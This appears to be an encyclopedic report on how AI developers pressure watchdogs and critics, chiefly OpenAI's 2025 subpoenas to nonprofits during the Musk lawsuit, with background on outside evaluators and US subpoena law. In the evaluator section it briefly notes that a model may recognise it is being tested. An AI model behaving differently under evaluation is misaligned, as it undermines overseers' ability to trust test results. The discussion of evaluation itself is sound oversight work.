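# Legal and Reputational Pressure by AI Developers on Watchdog Nonprofits and Critics

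## AI watchdogs and the kinds of pressure a company can apply

AI watchdogs are people and organisations outside an AI company that monitor its conduct and publish what they find, but have no official power over it. They mostly focus on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some developers have responded to this scrutiny with legal demands, lawsuits, restrictive contracts, firings and public attacks. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits.

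Much conduct of this kind is lawful, and some of it is reasonable. A company may need evidence for a court case, it has secrets to protect from competitors, and it is free to tell the public that a critic is wrong. It is often hard to settle whether a particular act was ordinary self-defence or an attempt to silence someone, partly because people on both sides treat several separate questions as one.

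### Who watches, and what they depend on

The smallest watchdogs consist of little more than one person. In an early funding application for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, founder Tyler Johnston wrote that the group had started with less than $25,000 and some volunteers, and that Johnston was its only full-time employee. It had already co-led a petition against OpenAI and run a campaign to get an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The startup published an acceptable use policy, but Johnston thought the campaign had not yet been strong enough. A monitor of this size works largely from public documents, so no company can cut off its access to information. But it depends heavily on its reputation, and The Midas Project accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their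 leaders.

Policy groups have more staff and try to influence legislators and regulators. The AI Now Institute, whose leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission in 2021, also refuses corporate money, including money from the technology industry. Groups that refuse it depend on foundations and private donors, who can stop giving. The Center for AI Policy pressed Congress for AI safety laws. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, once announced that it would close within 30 days unless new donors appeared, saying that its traditional funders had declined to continue. A group with so little in reserve cannot afford an unexpected legal bill.

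Foundations pay for a good deal of this work, and some grantmakers check on companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that gives grants and grades AI companies on safety, used a 2025 questionnaire to ask developers for the names, purposes and headcounts of their technical safety teams. One company replied that it considered the matter confidential and preferred not to answer. The institute could publish the refusal but had no way to get the headcounts.

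Former employees often do know the number, but they may have signed contracts limiting what they can say, and they may still want to work in a small industry where the people they criticise know the people who hire. Journalists who depend on them as sources can keep their names out of an article but cannot replace a lost salary.

Independent evaluators are research groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and they depend on the company's permission, which other watchdogs mostly don't need. METR, one of the best known, takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It can test a model without the developer's help, as it did with two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only after the model is released. For years,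 even cooperative developers mostly showed evaluators the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too limited, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

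In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions, because a developer cannot publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious actors or competitors. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI followed in November with four groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the scope of the work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that the group can tell the public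 what conditions and limits it worked under. Transluce, a smaller research group, negotiated six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and published the conditions its staff would face in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These arrangements have critics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees (which METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last point seems right. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to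 stay on good terms with it, even if nobody at the company makes a threat. But such an evaluator may see training runs and internal deployments that a monitor reading published documents will never see. Outside scrutiny probably needs both kinds of watchdog, and a company can pressure them in quite different ways.

### Why outside scrutiny matters

Developers still write most of their own safety rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it leaves the substance of the framework to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Such a law has little effect unless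 someone compares the framework with what the company did. The state can do that, and so can a nonprofit. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, while OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

Federal policy relies more on trusting companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2026, companies pledged, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by advocates who support whistleblowers, objected that under a voluntary scheme a company shares what it likes and hides the rest. They cited three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information,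 which the researchers dispute.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Watchdogs can't issue subpoenas. But an agency first has to decide that something is worth investigating, and outsiders who have already read the documents or heard from an insider can give it a reason to do so.

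The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a general theory of this role in *Tripartism* (1991). A regulator and a company that deal with each other year after year tend to learn to cooperate, which saves both of them money. But familiarity also makes it easier for the company to win the regulator over, until the regulator puts the company's interests before the public's. Rotating inspectors or tightening the rules reduces that danger but also destroys the useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group with the right to see whatever the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and go to court if the regulator will not. Such a group can punish the company directly or embarrass a regulator who ignores violations. Without a third party, Braithwaite later wrote in *Responsive regulation*, regulation will be "captured and corrupted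 by money power". The idea works only if the groups are independent, well informed and strong enough to withstand a conflict. A company can win over a public interest group too, so rival groups must be able to replace it, and a group with legal rights but no information or resources will achieve little. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical", and a reply, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argued that they had underestimated the influence of interest groups and that giving such groups regulatory powers was unlikely to serve the general welfare. AI watchdogs in the United States mostly fill this role without the rights Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, so they depend even more on their own money, sources and willingness to face a conflict.

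### Means, effect and purpose

Pressure here means anything a company does that makes it more expensive, risky or time-consuming to scrutinise or criticise the company. Three questions about it need separate answers: how the company applied it, how it affected the watchdog, and what the company was trying to achieve.

The means of pressure is usually easier to establish than its effects or purpose, because a subpoena, a contract or a public statement can be read. Some effects, such as legal bills and staff hours, leave records. But the most important is often a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear legal, financial or personal consequences, and unwritten articles are difficult to count. Purpose is the hardest to establish because outsiders rarely see the email in which someone explains why the company acted. They have to infer it, sometimes on strong evidence,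 from the timing, from who did and did not receive a demand, and from how far the demand went beyond what the stated reason required.

The effect of a legal demand can differ from its purpose, as a hypothetical case shows. A software company is suing a former supplier over unpaid refunds. Its lawyers learn that a charity with two employees once published some of the supplier's invoices, and they send the charity a routine demand for copies, unaware that it is also preparing a critical report on the software company. The charity has no lawyer and four months of savings, and its directors respond by shelving the report. The demand has deterred speech, though nobody meant it to. Now suppose that an executive at the same company has an identically worded demand sent to a national newspaper, hoping to frighten a reporter off a story. The newspaper's lawyers object, and the story runs as planned.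 This time the company meant to deter speech and failed.

A company's actions can harm a watchdog even when the company acts in good faith, so the harm does not prove malice. If small groups fall silent whenever they receive a legal demand, whatever its motive, cheaper legal help would do some good. Punishing the sender makes sense only if the sender did something improper.

Companies can apply four broad kinds of pressure. First, a company involved in a lawsuit can require a watchdog outside the case to hand over files or answer questions. Second, it can sue the critic. A suit that serves to silence criticism through its cost more than its merit is called a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation). Third, a company can restrict insiders through dismissal or contracts. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosure of non-public information, and nearly every technology company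 has a good reason to use one. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism even when it is true and reveals no secret. Fourth, a company can publicly attack a critic's motives, competence or funding. These attacks need no court or contract and can be hard to tell from a fair reply.

### How a US lawsuit and a subpoena work

According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a federal civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and delivers a copy to the defendant. In the complaint, the plaintiff describes the harm, explains how the defendant caused it, and asks the court to award money or order the defendant to stop. To win at trial, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Judges encourage the two sides to settle, so many cases never reach trial.

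Discovery is the stage between the complaint and the trial in which each side can demand documents and testimony. The usual tools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil procedures*, are requests for documents, written questions called interrogatories, and depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness in person. The witness answers under oath, and a court reporter records every word. Discovery costs money before anyone has decided who is right, so a lawsuit can hurt a defendant who would have won.

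During discovery, either side in a lawsuit can serve a nonparty subpoena, a binding demand for relevant documents or testimony from someone who is neither plaintiff nor defendant. U.S. Courts' *Rule 45. Subpoena* governs these demands in federal court. A judge does not have to approve them first. Courts once issued subpoenas by specific order, then let clerks hand them out signed but otherwise blank. Since a 1991 amendment, a lawyer entitled to practise in the court can sign one alone. Ellis (2025), a civil rights attorney, counts the subpoena among a lawyer's most powerful tools because it gives the lawyer the court's coercive power.

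Under the rule, someone who receives a demand for documents can object in writing within 14 days, or by the deadline for handing them over if that is earlier. The sender must then either drop the demand or file a motion to compel, which asks a court to order compliance. Any such order must protect anyone who is not a party to the case from significant expense. The recipient can also go to court first by filing a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The court must grant it if the demand allows too little time, asks for legally protected material, imposes an undue burden, or requires compliance beyond the rule's geographical limits, which for documents generally means more than 100 miles away. If trade secrets are at stake, the court can choose whether to grant it.

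The sender of a subpoena must also take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden or expense, and a court must penalise a sender who does not, sometimes by making it pay the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees. But these protections take work to use. A recipient who withholds documents as privileged has to describe them in enough detail for the other side to judge the claim, so someone has to go through the files. A court can hold in contempt anyone who ignores a subpoena without adequate excuse. A charity with two employees therefore has about two weeks to find a lawyer, work out what it holds and decide what to refuse.

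## OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to nonprofits

At least seven nonprofits faced subpoenas from OpenAI in the second half of 2025, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. None was a party to the case, but all had criticised or questioned OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was paying its critics, but several recipients thought it wanted to scare them.

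### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, with Musk as a co-founder and donor, and later added a for-profit arm. By 2024 it was planning to become more like an ordinary company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to approve the change, because a charity's assets must keep serving the public. Critics feared that the nonprofit would lose control of the business or receive too small a share of it.

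Musk filed the suit on 5 August 2024 and expanded it that November, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). He alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had taken advantage of his altruism to get money for the venture. The sum was $45 million in some accounts and $38 million in later ones. Musk also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. OpenAI publicly called the suit Musk's fourth attempt at the same claims and part of a strategy of harassment meant to slow OpenAI down and help xAI.

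Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, filed an amicus brief (an outside party's filing meant to inform the court) in the case. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that the brief supported some of Musk's arguments. The brief later became OpenAI's main reason for its interest in Encode.

In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman refused. On 9 April OpenAI, which Musk was suing, filed counterclaims against him. It accused him of a "relentless" campaign of press attacks, hostile posts to more than 200 million followers, a pretextual demand for corporate records, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid". In August the judge allowed the counterclaims to proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

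The counterclaims gave OpenAI a plausible reason to question outsiders. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, the payments might help prove a campaign of harassment. Without the counterclaims, it would be much harder to see how a small charity's bank records were relevant to promises Altman allegedly made to Musk years earlier.

OpenAI changed its plans in May 2025 and said that its nonprofit would keep control. Musk amended his complaint and continued the lawsuit, according to *Musk v. Altman et al*, Law360's running list of rulings and filings in the case. Many of the nonprofits also continued their opposition, because the new plan did not settle how much of the company OpenAI's nonprofit would own or who would govern it.

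OpenAI had meanwhile started looking for people who might have helped Musk with the bid. Its lawyers subpoenaed Meta in June, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*, a TechCrunch report. The lawyers had learned that Musk had discussed the bid, including possible financing, with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune (2026) later reported from court documents that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent or made an offer. OpenAI was therefore right in at least one case to suspect that Musk had looked for allies, but it had much less evidence for its suspicions about the nonprofits.

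### How the subpoenas arrived

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). OpenAI sent the first to Encode's corporate address, according to Calvin, and a sheriff's deputy brought the second to his home in Washington, DC, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin had been getting strange phone calls for several days before that, according to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, which is based on reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

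Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said on X that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor and that deputies commonly deliver legal papers as part-time work. He said the server had phoned ahead to arrange a time, so the visit should not have been a surprise. The two accounts are compatible, since Calvin may not have understood what the calls were about, and even a routine delivery can frighten the recipient.

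On 19 August, while Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project was in California, a roommate texted that a man was knocking on their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, again one for the organisation and one for its founder. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, reports these details and is the fullest account of who received what. Johnston said in a later interview, reported by Landymore, that it was "a bit scary" that a company as valuable as OpenAI had the address.

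Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received one on 2 October. The other four organisations that Field lists are the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). The dates on which OpenAI served these four are not public.

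### What OpenAI asked for

The text of OpenAI's demands is the best evidence of what it wanted. Kwon posted all nine requests from one of the Encode subpoenas, apparently the one addressed to Calvin, and the newsletter writer thezvi transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*.

Six of the nine requests concerned Musk, his possible allies or the takeover bid. OpenAI asked for documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode, any money he had given it or considered giving it, and any role he had in an open letter about the restructuring. It asked for everything about the February bid. It also asked for Encode's communications with Musk, Zuckerberg, Meta or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit, and for evidence that any of them had coordinated with Encode on its lobbying or public statements.

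The other three did not depend on any connection with Musk:

- documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, with the name of every contributor and the amount and date of every contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any possible change to it
- "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI"

When Calvin received the subpoenas, California's legislature was still debating SB 53 and Encode was lobbying for it. Read literally, OpenAI's request covered every email anyone at Encode had written about the bill. The request mentioned possible coordination with Musk over the bill, but only as an example.

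Calvin said OpenAI had demanded private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* described the demand in similar terms. The published requests don't single out any of those groups, but a request for every message about SB 53 would include messages with them. Calvin's account therefore fairly describes the effect of the request, though not its wording.

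Kwon also published Johnston's subpoena, which did not mention SB 53. It asked for every funding source and all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, and added a request for documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit entity. The request about OpenAI's structure was probably the most dangerous for The Midas Project. The group had co-published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's history that relied partly on confidential conversations with former employees, and had organised an open letter that more than 10,000 people signed. Johnston said the request amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring.

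Most of what is known about OpenAI's demands to the other five comes from the recipients' descriptions. In the table, "Page" refers to Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee whose posts thezvi reproduced.

| Recipient | Part in the dispute | Known demands | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and Nathan Calvin | Amicus brief in Musk's case; open letter; lobbying for SB 53 | Links to Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute; all funders; OpenAI's structure; SB 53 | Objected and refused to produce documents |
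| The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston | The OpenAI Files; open letter | Links to Musk and Meta; all funders; OpenAI's structure and investors | Withheld at least some documents |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | Links to Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta; all information on OpenAI's structure and governance | Called the subpoena "over-broad"; production not public |
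| Ekō | Petition on OpenAI's nonprofit mission | All documents on OpenAI's governance, according to Page | Not public |
| Future of Life Institute and Max Tegmark | Campaigns on large-scale AI risks | "Quite broad", according to its co-founder Anthony Aguirre; text not public | Not public |
| LASST | Open letter against the restructuring | OpenAI's governance; the California bills SB 1047 and AB 501 | Not public |
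| CANI | Opposed the move to a for-profit structure | Text not public; OpenAI's lawyer spoke of identifying its funders | Denied ties to Musk; production not public |

OpenAI's requests to LASST covered bills other than SB 53. They included SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion. AB 501 could plausibly be connected to a lawsuit about the conversion. It is much harder to see how SB 1047 was connected to Musk's donations, unless OpenAI believed that Musk was directing the whole range of its critics.

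The San Francisco Foundation, a large grantmaker, does not fit that belief well. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, told Field that the foundation had met with OpenAI months earlier to ask about the restructuring and had said then that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Bell called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" to find out the foundation's strategy. A lawyer may reasonably want a formal answer rather than the foundation's word, but OpenAI could have gotten one by asking about Musk, without demanding everything the foundation held on OpenAI's structure.

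### The court narrows OpenAI's discovery

While it was sending the subpoenas, OpenAI was arguing in court over how far it could investigate the takeover bid. Meta had objected to its subpoena in July, and OpenAI asked for a court order in August. Meta replied that it could have no evidence of a joint bid because it had not joined one, and that OpenAI should seek the evidence from those who had, according to Fortune (2025). Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI already had documents about the bid from Musk and xAI, and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, according to Malay Mail (2025). OpenAI asked the judge to reject those arguments.

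A magistrate judge, who handles matters such as discovery for the trial judge, blocked OpenAI from further inquiry into Musk's bid to buy the company and into any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, Law360, 29 August 2025) reports that this discovery would have to wait. The judge had earlier let OpenAI explore Musk's attempts to acquire it, but reconsidered after seeing "the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening", as quoted by Field.

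Calvin was right that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's conduct of discovery, but the reported ruling was about the bid and Meta. It didn't cancel the subpoenas to the nonprofits, and no public ruling decides whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's donor list or its emails about SB 53. Some commentators have read too much into the ruling. thezvi, for example, wrote that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far it went beyond asking whether Encode was working with a competitor. The ruling probably did weaken the subpoenas to the nonprofits in practice, since OpenAI could hardly insist that a three-person charity answer questions about Meta's role when the court had just stopped it from asking Meta the same questions.

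Both sides fought hard over discovery throughout the case. The court ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the board's brief firing of Altman, and later its planning documents for the restructuring. In July the trial judge criticized both Musk and OpenAI in what a Law360 headline called an "over-litigated" suit. Musk's process servers and investigators tried 11 times to reach a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person before the court let them send the subpoena by Federal Express. Unlike Johnston, who had never worked at OpenAI, that witness had an obvious connection to the dispute.

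### OpenAI's explanation

Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the San Francisco Standard for an article published in September that the purpose of the subpoenas was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and about whether their backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors" worth billions of dollars. O'Leary accused the groups of evading the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* summarises the interview, and Al-Sibai adds that the funders OpenAI had in mind might include Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, two investors in Anthropic. Earlier, on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative had suggested that competitors were funding them and asked those funders to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

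Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to describe the request about the bill publicly, because he did not want to distract from the debate over it. He posted on 10 October, and Kwon replied the same day. Kwon wrote that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who was trying to damage it for financial gain. He said Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funders. For an AI safety group to side with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", he wrote, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company.

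Kwon also described the subpoenas as a routine way to gather facts once an outside group had joined a legal fight. They were not accusations, Kwon said, and a group with no relevant documents could say so. In a second post, Kwon applied this reasoning to the other recipients, writing that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued. OpenAI wanted to know who paid for the campaigns and whether anyone had coordinated them, according to the post. Kwon defended the word "all" in the SB 53 request as standard language that lawyers on each side would then negotiate down.

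Some of this is persuasive. Lawyers routinely ask for more than they expect to get. OpenAI had a pending counterclaim about a campaign against it, and Musk had tried to recruit at least one powerful ally. Page, a critic of the restructuring, accepts that the counterclaim gave OpenAI a legal right to relevant information from outsiders, provided its requests were narrow and it had some basis for making them.

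But Page makes three points that Kwon's posts do not really address. Encode's amicus brief included information about who had funded it. LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs, so Kwon's explanation for Encode could not apply to them. The groups had also publicly criticised Musk, which makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that they were fronts for him. Page had worked with several of the recipients on an open letter and was hardly neutral, but the first two points can be checked against court records.

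O'Leary's account fits the breadth of OpenAI's demands better than Kwon's does, but it ties them less closely to the lawsuit. To find out whether Musk was behind its critics, OpenAI could ask about Musk, as six of its nine requests to Encode more or less did. An interest in Moskovitz or Omidyar would explain why it also wanted the name of every donor. But a donation from an investor in Anthropic would not help OpenAI show, for its counterclaim, that Musk was harassing it.

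Kwon said that a group with nothing relevant could "simply respond that way." A group could answer the questions about Musk like this, but Encode could not answer the request about SB 53 that way, because it had spent months lobbying for the bill and obviously had documents about it.

Kwon also denied that the subpoenas had anything to do with opposition to regulation. "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards," Kwon wrote, adding that OpenAI had been among the first to sign the European Union's AI code of practice and still tested its models with US and British government institutes. But Field reported that OpenAI had publicly fought the bill. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as opposition. In a letter to Newsom's office, OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed a safety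 agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European code. OpenAI had done both, so on its face the change would have excused it from much of the law. A company can reasonably prefer one national standard to separate state rules, and requesting an amendment is different from requesting a veto. Still, Encode was lobbying for a stronger law than OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI demanded Encode's files on the subject while both were still trying to influence the outcome.

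James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how proof that Musk had funded the nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, given how speculative the links looked. He said the approach might suit litigation between two giants but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. No court issued a public ruling on whether OpenAI's requests to the nonprofits were legally excessive.

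Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, without any executive deciding to go after advocates of SB 53. Lee didn't think this would be much better than deliberate intimidation. This may be how the requests came to be written, but once they were public, Kwon defended them when he could easily have said that the lawyers had overreached.

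### Joshua Achiam's dissent

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's posts within hours, writing that "this doesn't seem great". Achiam acknowledged that saying so might put Achiam's whole career at risk and said these were personal views.

Achiam said Musk was "certainly out to get us" and thought OpenAI had every reason to take part in debates about AI regulation. But Achiam objected that OpenAI had plenty of public ways to fight Musk and productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53, and that a company that wants people to trust it with great power can lose that trust if it even appears to target "the little guy". Achiam compared the episode to OpenAI's earlier crisis over nondisparagement clauses, when the company recognised and corrected a mistake, and warned that dangerous uses of power tend to grow out of many small, borderline choices that nobody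 challenges.

Achiam's posts are evidence of how the subpoenas looked to a senior employee who believed in the company and largely shared its view of Musk. He did not say that the subpoenas were illegal or that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, and his posts give no sign that he knew who had approved them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known about the subpoenas.

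### What OpenAI got

Encode did not give OpenAI any of the requested material. It sent a written objection, explained that Musk did not fund it, and said it would not hand over its private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account is consistent with this. He wrote that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

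Johnston found a lawyer and learned that other lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that The Midas Project did not have to produce everything. By October the group had not handed over the full set of documents, though Field's account does not make clear whether it handed over some. As a further consequence, insurers began refusing to cover the group. The other five recipients have not said publicly what, if anything, they produced.

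No public report or summary of the case mentions a motion to compel against any of the seven, which OpenAI would normally have needed to overcome an objection. Such a motion could have gone unnoticed, because one against a group outside California would usually go to a court near that group and might never appear on the main docket. OpenAI did go to court over Meta's documents in the same case, and in early September it told the judge that two close associates of Musk, Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, were failing to comply with their subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk associates Zilis, Birchall must produce documents as depositions loom* (2025).

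The public record does not show why OpenAI pursued those witnesses and not Encode. It may have believed Encode's denial, or decided after the August ruling that it would probably lose. The publicity may have made a court fight too damaging. The documents may also never have mattered much to its case, as one would expect if OpenAI mainly wanted to unsettle critics or learn their plans.

The subpoena to the Future of Life Institute is especially puzzling. The institute received it on 2 October, and Kwon announced on 10 October that discovery was closed. Federal rules normally give a recipient 14 days to object, but only eight had passed. Kwon may have meant that discovery was closed only for the current phase of the case.

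OpenAI completed its restructuring that month. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later listed the subpoenas among the reasons other nonprofits were uneasy about the new foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company.

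The timing of the subpoenas is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm the group with paperwork in the weeks before the two attorneys general made their decision. The subpoenas did arrive in those weeks, and during the debate over SB 53. But discovery was also about to close, so a lawyer with no interest in politics would have sent them at about the same time.

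### The trial and the missing link to Musk

In January 2026 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused OpenAI's request to decide Musk's fraud claims without a trial, according to Law360. Musk dropped those claims just before the trial in April, leaving his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

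The jury heard three weeks of testimony and reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May after less than two hours of deliberation. It found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

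OpenAI therefore won, but the verdict is not evidence for or against the company's suspicions of the nonprofits. The jury decided Musk's claims but not OpenAI's counterclaims, where secret payments to critics would have mattered most. The jury also never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted with "unclean hands", which concerned his attempts to hire away OpenAI's employees, not his funding of anyone.

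No public evidence from before or during the trial shows that Musk funded or directed any of the seven organisations' campaigns against the restructuring. The Future of Life Institute did have a well-known tie to Musk, who gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. That may explain why OpenAI named the institute alongside Meta in its requests to Encode, but a donation from a decade earlier is weak evidence of a campaign in 2025. OpenAI suspected CANI partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

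OpenAI has not withdrawn its broader accusation. On a web page it published after the trial, it says that Musk ran a smear campaign through intermediaries and worked with Zuckerberg to undermine the company. The page names none of the seven nonprofits. If OpenAI had found that Musk was paying one of them, it would have had strong reason to say so there, though a court order could be keeping some of the documents confidential.

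## When a subpoena is legitimate fact-finding and when it is harassment

No court has publicly ruled on whether OpenAI asked the nonprofits for too much, but US law has well-developed tests for such demands. A judge considers how closely the material relates to the lawsuit, how hard it would be to produce, and how disclosure would affect the recipient's political activity. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure forbids lawyers to make discovery requests for an improper purpose such as harassment, but a judge can usually refuse an excessive demand without ruling on the sender's motive.

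### Relevance, proportionality and burden

Under Rule 26, a party can obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defence in the case, unless a legal privilege protects it. *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (Cousins, 2013), a magistrate judge's ruling on an oil company's demands to an environmental group, applies the same limit to nonparty subpoenas. OpenAI could therefore use a subpoena to look for evidence that Musk was harassing it, but not to find out in general who wants governments to regulate AI.

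Law360's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* (2018) explains that since 2015, Rule 26 has explicitly required discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case as well as relevant. A judge must also cut back requests that duplicate others, that the sender could satisfy from a more convenient source, or that would cause more trouble than they are worth. A search through ten years of a charity's email might be disproportionate even if it turned up one relevant message about Musk.

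The written objection is the most useful of Rule 45's protections for a small group because the sender must then get a court order to enforce the subpoena. The committee that drafted the rule intended this, and its 1970 notes, which U.S. Courts reproduces, call the objection "full protection" for that reason. Objections usually rest on privilege, relevance, or the burden and expense of complying, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's guide, *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. The procedure covers demands for documents, so a person ordered to testify can't avoid appearing just by sending an objection.

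A judge who enforces or narrows a subpoena can also shift some of the cost to the sender, but a small charity that decides to fight can't count on getting its money back. Rule 45 protects a nonparty from significant expense "resulting from compliance", which most naturally means the cost of finding and handing over documents. A group can recover its legal fees for resisting the demand as a penalty if the judge finds that the sender failed to take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden. Law360 also found that courts applied the rule's protections inconsistently.

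### Associational privilege

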